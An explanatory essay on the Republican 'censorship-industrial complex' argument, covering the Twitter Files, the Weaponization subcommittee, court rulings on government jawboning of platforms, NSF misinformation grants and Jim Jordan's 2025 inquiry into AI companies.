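# The House Republican "censorship-industrial complex" critique and Jim Jordan's inquiry into AI companies

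## Where did the "censorship-industrial complex" argument come from?

Critics use the term "censorship-industrial complex" for what they allege is a network of federal agencies, university researchers, nonprofits and technology companies that worked together to suppress lawful, mostly conservative speech online. These critics include Republican members of Congress, activists who served in the first Trump administration, and a few journalists who do not call themselves conservatives. Their chief ally in Congress is Jim Jordan of Ohio, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee. In 2023 and 2024, his committee made this argument against social media companies and the officials who dealt with them. It extended the argument to artificial intelligence in December 2024, and in March 2025 Jordan asked sixteen AI companies for records of their dealings with the Biden administration.

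The phrase plays on the "military-industrial complex" that President Eisenhower warned of in 1961. Its proponents use it to describe what they see as an actual system with a purpose. Weingarten (2025), a journalist, told senators that the system dates from the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's first election. He argued that officials decided people had voted wrongly because bad ideas had spread on social media, and then used the fight against "disinformation" as an excuse to manage what the public could read.

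The argument involved software from early on. In *Written Statement*, his testimony to Jordan's subcommittee, Taibbi (2023) described an effort to use machine learning to make the internet an instrument of censorship. Mike Benz, a former State Department official, had told Taibbi much the same a week earlier in a live audio discussion. The researcher Renée DiResta (2026) published the transcript as *Matt Taibbi and Mike Benz*. Benz argued that language-processing software let platforms act against posts in advance, where before 2016 they had mostly reacted. Chatbots broaden the concern because a company that trains a model decides what it will and will not produce, so an official who sways that decision could affect the answers that millions of people get.

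The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. Twitter may delete a post, even for a bad reason, and an AI company may train its model to refuse a question, without violating anyone's constitutional rights. Officials may tell a company that a post is false and ask it to review the post, but they may not threaten to use state power to make the company remove speech that the government could not lawfully ban. Informal pressure of this sort is usually called "jawboning". The hard cases lie between a request and a command, because a company may feel pressured by an email from the FBI even if it contains no threat. To show a constitutional violation, the critics need more than proof that officials and companies talked, or that posts came down afterwards. They need evidence that officials in effect compelled the result, or that a nominally private group was acting on the government's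 behalf.

### What the Twitter Files showed

The grievance predates the phrase "censorship-industrial complex". Type Investigations' *How ideas of a vast censorship network moved from the online fringe* (2026) recounts how an anonymous former Facebook employee said in 2016 that the site was suppressing conservative news in its "trending" section, and how the grievance grew as platforms cracked down on Russian propaganda, claims about Covid-19 and, after 6 January 2021, Trump himself. In April 2022 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) announced a Disinformation Governance Board but explained it badly. The board's director left within three weeks, and the board never met. The critics still lacked a view from inside a platform.

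Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and soon opened its internal records to a handful of writers, including Matt Taibbi, Bari Weiss, Michael Shellenberger and Lee Fang. Taibbi said he had accepted certain conditions, which he did not disclose. Weiss named one condition, that her team publish first on Twitter. In the discussion that DiResta transcribed, Taibbi said he sent in search requests covering email, Slack and other systems, a team elsewhere pulled the material, and he read it on site. He thought it came back too quickly for anyone to be vetting it much. Fang likewise wrote, in *MSNBC's Mehdi Hasan Gets Basic Facts Wrong on DHS Content Moderation Partnership*, that Twitter had no input on his searches.

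The first instalment, in December 2022, covered Twitter's decision in October 2020 to block a *New York Post* story about a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, whose father was then running for president. In the records, staff argued over whether the story fell under the company's ban on hacked material. Jack Dorsey, the chief executive, reversed the decision within days and called it a mistake. Musk announced that Twitter had acted under government orders. Taibbi, who had read the documents, wrote that he saw no evidence of government involvement in the laptop decision, though sources recalled a general warning from law enforcement about foreign hacks.

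Weiss showed that Twitter had quietly limited the reach of certain accounts, including that of Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford professor who opposed Covid lockdowns, but this was the company's own decision. Later instalments involved the government. Taibbi published messages in which the FBI alerted Twitter to accounts it suspected of spreading election misinformation, some of them small and apparently joking. Fang reported that Twitter had for years tolerated covert accounts that the US military ran to influence opinion in the Middle East. In March 2023 Taibbi turned to lists of suspect accounts from the Global Engagement Center, the State Department's office against foreign propaganda, and to outside research groups.

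The Twitter Files showed that agencies regularly sent reports to Twitter and that some suspensions followed those reports. They are much weaker evidence that the government compelled Twitter to act. In June 2023, when Musk owned the company, Twitter's own lawyers denied in court that the documents showed government coercion. The Files also do not establish how one-sided the requests were. Taibbi himself reported that Twitter received and honoured requests from both parties, including the Trump White House. The writers searched by name and keyword and published excerpts, which is a better way to find a striking email than to determine how typical it was.

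### From the Files to Congress

After taking control of the House in January 2023, Republicans created the Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government on 10 January by a party-line vote of 221 to 211. Jordan became its chairman. Axios' *House creates panel to probe "weaponization" of federal agencies* (2023) reported that Republicans expected to use the subcommittee to pursue the Twitter Files. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 12* (2023) gave it a broad mandate covering how agencies work with companies and nonprofits "to facilitate action against American citizens", along with any other civil-liberties issue. The resolution set a deadline of 2 January 2025 for a final report. The full Judiciary Committee could issue subpoenas on the subcommittee's behalf.

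Taibbi and Shellenberger testified on 9 March 2023. Taibbi told the members that Twitter, Facebook, Google and others had built a formal system for receiving moderation requests "from every corner of government", and that for every agency scanning Twitter there were perhaps twenty "quasi-private" bodies doing the same. He credited the phrase "censorship-industrial complex" to Shellenberger, whose 68-page submission was titled *The Censorship Industrial Complex* (2023). In his spoken remarks, which he published as *EXPOSED*, Shellenberger called on Congress to defund and dismantle the complex immediately.

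Democrats rejected the premise. Connolly (2023) called it "totally unfounded and disproven" and a conspiracy theory in *Opening Statement*. Some Democrats attacked the witnesses instead. Soave (2023) sided with the witnesses in *Democrats Deride the Twitter Files Reporters as 'So-Called Journalists'*, a report for the libertarian magazine *Reason*. The committee adopted the term it had heard, and in May 2024 its staff put "censorship-industrial complex" in the title of a report on the Biden White House and the platforms.

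### Twenty-two million tweets

On the morning of the hearing, Taibbi posted a new thread about the Election Integrity Partnership (EIP), a Stanford-led consortium that tracked claims about the 2020 election and reported some posts to platforms. Two of his assertions, about the scale of the EIP's work and the government's involvement in it, mattered a great deal to the theory. He wrote that, by the EIP's own data, it had "succeeded in getting nearly 22 million tweets labeled" before the vote. He also quoted a Twitter employee's note as "According to CIS[A], escalated via EIP", which made CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency inside DHS, the source of the complaint.

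The television host Mehdi Hasan confronted him with both on MSNBC on 6 April 2023. In the EIP's report, the "22 million" figure is the size of a research data set. Techdirt's *Mehdi Hasan Dismantles The Entire Foundation Of The Twitter Files* reproduced the breakdown of the 21,897,364 tweets and retweets: 5,888,771 came directly from entries in the EIP's tracking system, 1,094,115 shared links from those entries, and 14,914,478 turned up in keyword searches. More than two-thirds of the total were search results. DiResta writes in *When Matt Taibbi Met Mike Benz* that the researchers added up the tweets after the election to measure how far the rumours had travelled. The EIP flagged 2,890 tweets to Twitter, about one for every 7,600 in the data set.

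That smaller figure may understate the reach of the flagging, because a label on a much-shared tweet presumably showed on its retweets as well. But even counting every tweet and retweet that came directly from the tracking system, the total is under six million, and the platforms took no action on most of what the EIP reported, so the data can't support a figure of 22 million labelled tweets.

The other error was that Taibbi changed "CIS" in the employee's note to "CISA". CIS is the Center for Internet Security, a private nonprofit. He admitted this on air and deleted the tweet. He did not retract the 22 million figure, and The Daily Beast's *MSNBC Host Mehdi Hasan Makes Matt Taibbi Squirm* quotes him saying "I stand by my story". A week later Stacey Plaskett, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, sent him a letter asking him to correct the record, which House Judiciary Committee Democrats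 (2023) published. The letter cited the criminal penalties for false testimony, which include up to five years in prison.

Taibbi (2023) replied that he had confused the two bodies because they were "hand-in-glove partners". CIS had received $38 million in federal money from September 2020, nearly all of it from DHS, and it ran the channel that carried election officials' complaints to both CISA and the EIP. Fang backed him with emails. In one chain from October 2020, a CIS official told CISA that he hoped the platforms would take down a claim about ballots in a California dumpster, and cited the number of the EIP's ticket, its tracking-system entry on the claim. The message reached Twitter, where staff noted that they had no evidence of foreign influence but deleted the tweet.

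This is a good answer to anyone who concluded from the mistake that CISA had no part in the reporting, but a weaker defence of what Taibbi said. Fang wrote that the mistake appeared only in a tweet and did not affect the testimony. But Taibbi also told a congressman that Twitter's messages read "From CISA escalated by EIP", according to the hearing transcript in Plaskett's letter. In the emails, officials and contractors make requests but no threats.

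Stanford had said that the EIP made no recommendations to platforms about what to do with the posts it reported, and Plaskett's letter had repeated the claim. Two years later, Taibbi (2025) showed in *How I Almost Went to the Clink Over One Letter* that this was wrong, quoting EIP messages that came out after a long legal fight, among them "We recommend Twitter remove the tweet as it is a fairly clear violation". The messages don't support the 22 million figure, though, and Taibbi conceded that a newly circulated video of an EIP partner discussing it "doesn't change much".

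### Mike Benz and the spread of the phrase

Benz had used the same number a week before the hearing. On 2 March 2023 he joined the audio discussion that DiResta later published, introduced himself to Taibbi, and offered him "all of the missing pieces of the puzzle". He said that he had run the State Department's technology portfolio in 2020, that the EIP had, by its own account, "censored 22 million tweets", and that the total across platforms ran to hundreds of millions of posts. "Wow," Taibbi said. The timing makes it likely that Taibbi took the figure from Benz, though the recording does not prove it, since the EIP's report had been public since 2021. Shellenberger's reliance on Benz is clearer, because *Mike Benz*, published by his own outlet, Public, credited many of the insights in Shellenberger's testimony to Benz's research.

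DiResta is a party to this dispute. She worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which led the EIP, and Benz spent several minutes of the recording accusing her by name of directing government censorship. Jordan's committee subpoenaed her group's documents in April 2023. When a State Department official announced in August 2026 that old files proved a "censorship-by-proxy operation", she also published a rebuttal, *The "GEC Files" Don't Show a Censorship Operation* (DiResta, 2026). Her commentary on the recording is advocacy, and the transcript is best read without it. But she is right to press the checkable point that Benz moved to the State Department only in November 2020, about two months before the administration ended. His time there can hardly have shown him how the 2020 election work was done.

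Type Investigations, working with *MIT Technology Review*, tried to trace the phrase. Over nine months, the reporters scraped right-wing websites, read public records and analysed more than 100,000 social media posts. They found nearly 30,000 tweets about the "censorship industry" or "censorship-industrial complex" between September 2011 and March 2026, with a clear peak in the month of the hearing. John Solomon, a conservative journalist, told them he had used "censorship-industrial complex" as early as 2021. The first item on the subject that many different accounts shared was a February 2023 article by Margot Cleveland in *The Federalist*, with 168 accounts sharing it. Benz was the most prolific source, using one phrase or the other in more than 440 posts.

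The reporters partly acknowledge a weakness in their count. X (formerly Twitter) caps search results, so they could archive only some of the matching posts. They also collected the public timelines of accounts they already knew were active on the subject, including Benz's, which probably widened his lead over people whose posts they could find only by searching. The number of posts is also a poor guide to influence, since one tweet sharing Taibbi's testimony drew 40 million views. Solomon said of federally encouraged censorship, "It happened," and Taibbi told the reporters he did not regard censorship as a left-right issue. Benz did not respond to them.

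Where an idea came from does not determine whether it is true, although the investigation treats this one as a conspiracy theory throughout. The 22 million figure is false because of what the EIP was counting, regardless of who said it first. Parts of the argument also did not come through Benz. In October 2022, before Musk opened Twitter's records, Fang and Ken Klippenstein reported on CISA's efforts to influence what platforms allowed, relying mainly on a DHS whistleblower and documents revealed by a lawsuit.

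## Did the government coerce the platforms, and what have the courts said?

The committee's strongest evidence of coercion concerns the White House. Its staff report of 1 May 2024 draws on tens of thousands of documents, including internal emails from Meta (Facebook's parent), Alphabet (which owns Google and YouTube) and Amazon. The committee needed dozens of subpoenas and a threat to hold Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in contempt of Congress to get them. The staff argued that emails written at the time are the best evidence of why the companies changed their rules. They are right, so those emails also deserve more weight than anything the companies told Jordan years later.

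### What the White House asked for in 2021

On 2 March 2021 Andy Slavitt, a senior adviser on Biden's Covid response, emailed Amazon about "high levels of propaganda and misinformation and disinformation" in its bookstore. He and his colleagues had searched for books on vaccines and disliked the results. He added that a health warning beside the books "wouldn't be a great solution". Two days later Amazon staff were setting up a "Do Not Promote" label for anti-vaccine books, and one of them explained that "the impetus for this request is criticism from the Biden Administration". They had applied the label to 43 products by the morning of 9 March, and Amazon met White House officials later that day.

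Amazon's vice president of public policy told the committee that the company had already been considering the change for about a month, and that his team asked for a decision before the meeting. The talking points for the meeting included asking whether officials wanted books removed or only cared about search results, so after a week Amazon still didn't know what the White House wanted. The White House clearly sped up the decision and may well have settled it, but none of its messages to Amazon that the staff quoted contains a threat.

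Facebook resisted longer, but in February 2021 it began removing claims that the coronavirus was man-made. The committee's staff themselves call this step pre-emptive. That June, after Facebook had dropped the rule, an email to Zuckerberg attributed its adoption to "public pressure and tense conversations" with the new administration. The staff quoted the full phrase in a footnote but left "public pressure" out of the main text. Zuckerberg replied that when the company compromises its standards under pressure from an administration "in either direction, we'll often regret it later".

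By April the argument was about vaccines. Slavitt spent an hour on the phone with Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, outraged that Facebook had left up a joke meme likening the vaccines to asbestos. Clegg told him that removing it would be "a significant incursion into traditional boundaries of free expression". Rob Flaherty, the White House digital director, asked why a Tucker Carlson video questioning the vaccines broke no rule. Facebook answered that it had reviewed the video and would not remove it, but was showing it to fewer people.

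On 16 July Biden said that platforms like Facebook were "killing people". Five days later Facebook employees wrote a memo about content that the company left up but that they believed the White House wanted removed, including satire and true information about side effects. They advised against removing it. Clegg agreed, and wrote that he could not see Zuckerberg accepting such removals "in a million years". But the next day he warned colleagues that standing firm would mean "protracted and increasing acrimony", and asked for ideas "given the bigger fish we have to fry" with the administration. The staff, citing their interview with Clegg, say the bigger fish included data flows. On 2 August an employee circulated an urgent request for tougher options, "stemming from the continued criticism of our approach from the US administration".

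Facebook told the Surgeon General on 20 August what it had changed. The new measures mainly targeted twelve people whom a British nonprofit, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, blamed for most anti-vaccine content, a claim Facebook disputed. The measures fell well short of the list in the July memo. This is still the committee's best case, because Facebook employees said government criticism was why they were writing new rules, and a senior executive linked the matter to other business with the government.

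The case on YouTube is weaker. Flaherty pressed the company about "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules without doing so, and wrote that the concern was shared at the "highest (and I mean highest)" levels of the White House. On 21 September YouTube offered him a preview of a policy against videos that cast doubt on vaccines. He replied on 29 September that it "seems like a great step". The staff's summary of findings makes this look like approval of a draft, but a few pages later they say he sent the reply after YouTube had announced the policy. They quote no email in which YouTube gives White House pressure as its reason for the policy.

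### What Meta and Alphabet later conceded

In a letter to Jordan dated 26 August, Zuckerberg wrote that senior officials had "repeatedly pressured our teams for months to censor certain COVID-19 content" (Meta, 2024). He called the pressure wrong and said he regretted not having been more outspoken about it (Fortune, 2024). But he wrote that it was "our decision whether or not to take content down". He took responsibility for enforcement changes made "in the wake of this pressure", which comes close to saying that the pressure caused them. In these passages he did not say that anyone had threatened the company or broken the law.

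Techdirt's *Jim Jordan Celebrates Google Caving To His Pressure* (2025) quotes the key passages of a letter that a lawyer for Alphabet sent Jordan on 23 September 2025. The lawyer described "repeated and sustained outreach" from officials who pressed the company to remove Covid content that did not violate its policies. He called it "unacceptable and wrong" for any government to try to dictate moderation. He also wrote that Alphabet "continued to develop and enforce its policies independently", thus conceding that officials applied pressure but denying that they got their way. YouTube told the Senate Commerce Committee much the same, adding that it had rejected suggestions that did not fit its policies.

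Raskin (2025), the Judiciary Committee's senior Democrat, contrasted the Alphabet letter with testimony the committee had collected. A YouTube employee answered "No" when asked whether a government official had ever pressured them or their team to do their job in a specific way. The testimony counts against any claim that officials were directing YouTube's staff, but it doesn't contradict the letter. In 2021 the White House dealt mainly with YouTube's public policy team, which then asked the product team to give a briefing "to prevent anything from potentially spiraling out of control". Someone on the product team could therefore have been affected without ever hearing from an official.

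Critics reply that both letters were products of government pressure. As Techdirt pointed out, Alphabet was answering Jordan's subpoenas, and in its letter it both condemned official interference and promised to reinstate accounts whose removal Jordan's side had complained about. The Washington Examiner's *Google extends olive branch to conservatives as it seeks federal contracts* (2025) noted that the company also wanted government business at the time. Racket News' *Zuckerberg Defies the Borg* suggested that Zuckerberg wrote of his own volition, which is hard to accept because he offered his remarks "further to our cooperation with your investigation", to a committee that had threatened him with contempt. The pressure is a good reason to give little weight to the letters' expressions of regret, but it does not make either letter false, and the 2021 emails support the main factual admission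 in both.

### The line between persuasion and coercion

The Supreme Court held in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) that officials' informal threats can amount to censorship. A Rhode Island commission with no power to ban books had sent distributors lists of those it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers followed up to ask what the distributors had done. The Court reasoned that people do not lightly disregard an official's thinly veiled threats. In *NRA v. Vullo*, decided unanimously in May 2024, the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's chief insurance regulator had offered to be lenient about an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held that this was coercion if the allegations were true.

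Under these rulings, officials coerce a company when their conduct, in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's tone and power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned consequences. The Verge reported that Slavitt told Jordan's subcommittee "we had no intention of coercing" anyone, but his intention matters less than how a reasonable company would have understood him.

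Slavitt emailed Facebook on 15 March 2021, just after the *Washington Post* had reported on an internal Facebook study of vaccine doubts and Flaherty had written to the company under the subject line "You are hiding the ball". Slavitt said that dealings with Facebook were "not straightforward" and added, "Internally we have been considering our options on what to do about it." The committee's staff call this a vague threat.

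The email's tone is menacing. Slavitt had no regulatory power over Facebook, but he spoke for a White House with influence over the laws and agencies that regulate the company. Facebook's staff took the message seriously enough to alert Clegg the next day. But "options" might have meant only public criticism, and the complaint was mainly that Facebook was withholding information. Two weeks later Slavitt thanked Clegg for a good meeting, and in April Facebook refused to delete either the meme or the Carlson video. Compared with the regulator's alleged offer in *Vullo*, this email alone is a weak case of coercion.

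Together, the events of July make a stronger case for coercion. Four days after Biden's "killing people" remark, the White House communications director said on television that the administration was reviewing Section 230, the law that protects platforms from most lawsuits over what users post. Clegg wrote about "bigger fish" two days after that, and the request for tougher rules followed within two weeks. A judge could reasonably find an implied threat in that sequence, but could also find that the company was giving way to public criticism from a president, which the First Amendment allows.

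### *Missouri v. Biden* and the question of standing

Missouri, Louisiana and five individuals took the question to court in 2022. On 4 July 2023 Judge Terry Doughty, in Louisiana, granted a preliminary injunction that barred a long list of agencies and officials from most contact with platforms about lawful posts. If the allegations were true, he wrote, the case "arguably involves the most massive attack against free speech in United States' history". Masnick (2026), in *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed*, quotes that line without the "if". But Masnick, Techdirt's founder and a persistent critic of the case, is right about one exhibit, an email in which Flaherty swore at Facebook. Doughty treated it as evidence of coercion over content, but the committee's own report shows that Flaherty was complaining about a technical fault that had stopped Biden's Instagram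 account from gaining followers.

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out nine of the injunction's ten prohibitions that September. It rewrote the tenth to bar officials from coercing or significantly encouraging platforms to remove protected speech. The revised order covered the White House, the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the FBI, and the court soon added CISA. Masnick says that the appeals court "walked back nearly all" of the injunction, while the parties who settled the case wrote that the court upheld the ruling "in large part". Both descriptions are fair, because the judges narrowed the order but agreed that several agencies had probably broken the law.

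The Supreme Court suspended the injunction in October 2023 and reversed it on 26 June 2024, by six votes to three, in *Murthy v. Missouri*. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue. To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury, trace it to the defendant, and show that a court order would help. Because an injunction governs future conduct, these plaintiffs also had to show that they were likely to be injured again.

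Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, found that the plaintiffs had not shown that government pressure led to the restrictions on their posts. Each plaintiff needed evidence that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a topic before that platform restricted the plaintiff's posts on it. General evidence that officials had pressed platforms and that platforms had removed posts was not enough. The platforms had moderated Covid claims before the officials got involved and had their own reasons for doing so. Jill Hines, a Louisiana health activist whom Facebook had restricted, came closest, but Facebook had started restricting her before most of the communications she blamed. The White House's pressure on the platforms had also largely subsided by the time of the suit, so a new injury looked unlikely.

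The majority expressly declined to decide whether officials had violated the First Amendment, a point people on both sides often miss. It found that the plaintiffs lacked evidence tying officials to their injuries. Masnick overstates this when he writes that the justices repeatedly found "no evidence" of any censorship effort, although Barrett did add that some of Doughty's factual findings appeared clearly wrong.

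Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, would have ruled for Hines. He argued that one plaintiff with standing was enough, and that Facebook had tightened the rules that affected her while the White House was demanding that it do so. On the merits, he applied *Vullo*. He argued that Facebook depended on the government over Section 230, antitrust enforcement and European data rules, that officials had berated it for months, and that its executives had responded as if anxious to placate a superior. He thought the pressure was subtler than in *Vullo* but no less coercive, and called it "blatantly unconstitutional", a phrase the Louisiana Attorney General repeated when the case settled. He also warned that letting it stand would leave "an attractive model for future officials", in a passage quoted by the Standing for Freedom Center.

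In his dissent, Alito read the emails much as Jordan's committee did and made the fullest argument by any justice that the White House broke the law. The disagreement over standing also explains how the committee's report can be largely right about causes and still not support a winning lawsuit, because an email can show why Facebook changed a rule without showing whose posts it removed as a result.

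### How the case ended

Back in Louisiana, Doughty allowed the plaintiffs to gather more evidence on standing. The defendants effectively changed sides when Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and signed an order that day declaring that the previous administration had "trampled free speech rights". Two of the original plaintiffs, Jay Bhattacharya and Martin Kulldorff, left the suit because they had taken jobs in the health agencies they were suing. The remaining parties signed a settlement on 23 March 2026, and Particle News' *Judge Approves 10-Year Decree Curbing Federal Pressure on Social Media* reported that Doughty approved it.

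The terms, in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree*, are narrow:

| | Terms |
|---|---|
| Bound by the injunction | The Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA, with their employees |
| Forbidden | Threatening legal, regulatory or economic punishment to get protected speech removed or reduced; directing or vetoing a platform's moderation decisions |
| Still allowed | Giving platforms information they may use as they wish; calling a post false, if no threat goes with it |
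| Platforms | Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube only |
| Speech protected | Posts by Hines, Aaron Kheriaty and Jim Hoft, and official posts by Missouri and Louisiana |
| Duration | Ten years |
| Remedy | After 15 business days' notice, a court may order the offending statement withdrawn and declare it void |

The injunction does not cover AI companies, and it does not bind the FBI or the White House, even though the White House was the committee's main target. For everyone outside the named group, it adds nothing to what the First Amendment already required. Senator Eric Schmitt had brought the suit as Missouri's attorney general, and his office's *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) announced that the settlement "concludes" that the government censored Americans. But the parties agreed that, except where the text explicitly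 says otherwise, nobody may treat the decree as an admission or as evidence that the allegations were true. The decree's accounts of past censorship come from Trump's order, the plaintiffs' allegations and the Fifth Circuit's ruling, which the Supreme Court had reversed.

Hines and Hoft, who runs the website The Gateway Pundit, had also sued the researchers behind the EIP, in *Hines v. Stamos*. Doughty dismissed the case in 2026, again for lack of standing. According to the passages that Masnick reproduces, the judge found no evidence that the researchers had flagged Hines's post to Facebook. Nineteen tickets from the EIP and its successor on vaccine claims, the Virality Project, did involve Hoft's site, and in some of them the researchers recommended removing his posts. The platforms sometimes replied that they were reviewing a post, sometimes that it broke no rule, and sometimes that they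 had already labelled it. None of this established what the platforms had done because of the researchers. The dismissal carries some weight because Doughty had accepted nearly all of the plaintiffs' case against the government three years earlier.

### The same rule applied to the Trump administration

Chicago-area residents used Kassandra Rosado's Facebook group to report sightings of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents. The group had nearly 100,000 members, and Facebook's moderators had removed only five posts and comments from it. In October 2025 the activist Laura Loomer urged Attorney General Pam Bondi and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem to act. Two days later Facebook disabled the group. Techdirt's *Court To Bondi* (2026) quotes Bondi's announcement that Facebook had done so "following outreach" from the Justice Department, and Noem's promise to prosecute people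 who "dox our agents" (publish their personal details). The same month, Apple removed Eyes Up, an app for sharing videos of ICE operations.

Rosado and the app's makers sued, and in mid-April 2026 Judge Jorge Alonso held that they were likely to win. He relied on *Vullo* and, according to the Miami Herald, concluded that officials had effectively threatened Facebook and Apple with prosecution. His formal order in May barred the two departments from demanding that the companies suppress the group or the app, or pressuring them to do so.

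Unlike the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, these plaintiffs could prove that the government caused the removals. Both companies had reviewed the material and found that it complied with their rules, they removed it soon after the government stepped in, and officials publicly took credit. On 12 November 2026 the government agreed to make the injunction permanent, according to *Federal officials agree to end censorship of Facebook group and app*, a statement by FIRE, the free-speech organisation that represented the plaintiffs. Because the government settled, no appeals court will review Alonso's reasoning in this case.

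In July 2026 a federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked a State Department policy that the administration had presented as a way to fight censorship. Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* reports that the judge found a coalition of researchers likely to show that the policy unlawfully targeted people for protected viewpoints and for their work on content moderation. Because the coalition was challenging the government's own treatment of people who study platforms, it did not need to prove that officials had pressured a platform.

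## What did Jordan ask the AI companies, and what came of it?

On 18 December 2024, two weeks before the subcommittee's mandate expired, the committee's staff published *Censorship's Next Frontier*, which extended their argument from social media to AI. They warned that governments and platforms could use AI to find and suppress posts far faster than human moderators can, and that officials could pressure AI companies to restrict what their models produce.

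Other Republicans in Congress reasoned the same way. A Senate Commerce Committee document argued that officials who had focused on social media at CISA were now "setting their sights" on AI. Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican who sat on the subcommittee, complained in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI* that taxpayers were funding AI censorship tools while the government also sought control of the technology.

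### Grants for tools to police speech

The evidence about policing posts came mainly from an earlier staff report, dated 6 February 2024, on the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities. In 2021 the NSF started a funding program called Track F for projects on trust and authenticity in communication. Twelve teams received about $750,000 each, and six of them then received another $5 million each, for a total of $39 million. The staff wrote that Track F's purpose was to build "AI-powered censorship and propaganda tools" for governments and large technology companies.

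WiseDex, a University of Michigan project, fits that description best. Its developers offered platforms "Fast, Comprehensive Misinformation Enforcement" and planned to work with the EIP. Notes from their first pitch to the NSF describe "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship". Since the team chose that word itself, it is hard to argue that Jordan's staff misused it. But the NSF declined to fund the second phase, and a Michigan professor told The Federalist that WiseDex "is not currently active" (*After Trump's Election, Several NSF-Funded Censorship Tools Go Missing*, 2025).

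The other projects were a mixed group. Some of their developers answered the magazine's questions:

| Project | Intended use | NSF money | Outcome, or the developer's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course Correct, University of Wisconsin–Madison | A dashboard to help journalists spot misinformation about vaccines and elections | $5 million from 2022 | Now called Chime In; the university says it promotes checked health information and avoids content moderation |
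| Co-Insights, from the nonprofit Meedan | Scanning millions of posts for misinformation aimed at Asian-American and Pacific Islander communities | About $5.75 million | Ended in 2024; Meedan says the tools were opt-in and only added information |
| Crisis Observatory, Ohio State University | An AI system to separate credible from less credible information | Nearly $750,000 | The university calls it research to help first responders in disasters |
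| ARTT | A software assistant that suggests replies in heated discussions | Nearly $750,000 in 2021; the team reports $5 million more | Became a nonprofit, Discourse Labs, in 2024 |

Researchers led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got $750,000 for a project to teach people to judge what they read. They told the NSF that "broad swaths of the public cannot effectively sort truth from fiction online", and singled out rural and indigenous communities, military families and older adults. Conservatives understandably found this condescending, but teaching people to check a claim does not stop anyone from making it.

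In October 2023 the NSF's director told senators that the agency "does not engage in censorship". The Senate Commerce Committee (2023) quoted this testimony in a letter to him that December and asked whether he knew that some grantees had advised platforms to remove lawful posts. In 2025 a spokesman told The Federalist that the agency "plays no role in content policies" and that Congress had asked it to study online manipulation. He also said the programme had made no award since 2021, which is hard to reconcile with the second-phase money the magazine lists for 2022, unless he was counting only new projects.

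The agency's handling of the publicity hurt its case. After a conservative news service reported on Track F in February 2023, a programme manager wrote that he would see about pulling its videos down or locking the page "ASAP". The staff also found a media strategy that included a possible blacklist of conservative outlets. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Emails Show How Biden Officials Considered Covering Up Censorship Activities* reported the NSF's reply that it had never tried to conceal the programme, and that employees had drawn up the strategy against its official policy and without its leaders' knowledge. The Washington Examiner's *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research* (2024) reported that Jordan subpoenaed the agency hours after publishing the report, seeking what he called "the highest priority documents".

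Senior Democrats on the House Science Committee, which oversees the NSF, called the report a "baseless partisan attack". Their statement, from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee Targeting* (2024), described death threats against researchers, some of them students. That is a serious charge about the investigation's effects, but it doesn't answer the question about WiseDex. A better answer is that platforms are free to ignore the tool, so a grant for it coerces no one. The Federalist, which is hostile to these projects, named no post that a platform removed because of them. The critics have a stronger argument when they object to the government paying at all for software that judges disputed political claims.

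### From a risk framework to model testing

The staff based their claim that officials were trying to control AI models on a series of federal initiatives. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, issued a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The framework listed managing "harmful bias" as one characteristic of a trustworthy system. On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024.

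Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 had more force. It required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government, and it directed agencies to act against discrimination by algorithms. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let NIST's new AI Safety Institute test their major models before and after release. The staff thought each step involved officials more deeply in companies' decisions about what a model may produce.

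The commitments required little on bias. The companies promised to "prioritize research" into avoiding harmful bias and discrimination, according to JD Supra's *Tech Giants Pledge Responsible AI*. They also promised outside testing, public reports on what their systems could and could not do, and ways for users to recognise AI-generated content. The pledges did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account, the Associated Press noted in PBS News' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023).

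The staff nevertheless argued that "voluntary" was the wrong word, because companies would have feared retaliation if they refused. The argument has some merit. When the second group signed, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the pledges as an immediate step while the administration "moves urgently on regulatory action". A company could easily conclude that signing would help it when the rules came. In his letters of March 2025, Jordan also cited Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, who had told NPR that the administration would use "every lever" it had to enforce the commitments.

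Zients's remark is the nearest thing to a threat in the AI case. NPR published it on the day the White House announced the first pledges, so it cannot explain why those seven companies signed, though it might have influenced the nine that signed later. Zients was also talking about holding companies to promises that mostly concerned safety and security, and he didn't name any lawful speech he wanted suppressed. That makes the remark weak evidence under the courts' test for coercion. The committee had internal emails to show why Facebook changed its rules, but its staff were inferring the AI companies' motive.

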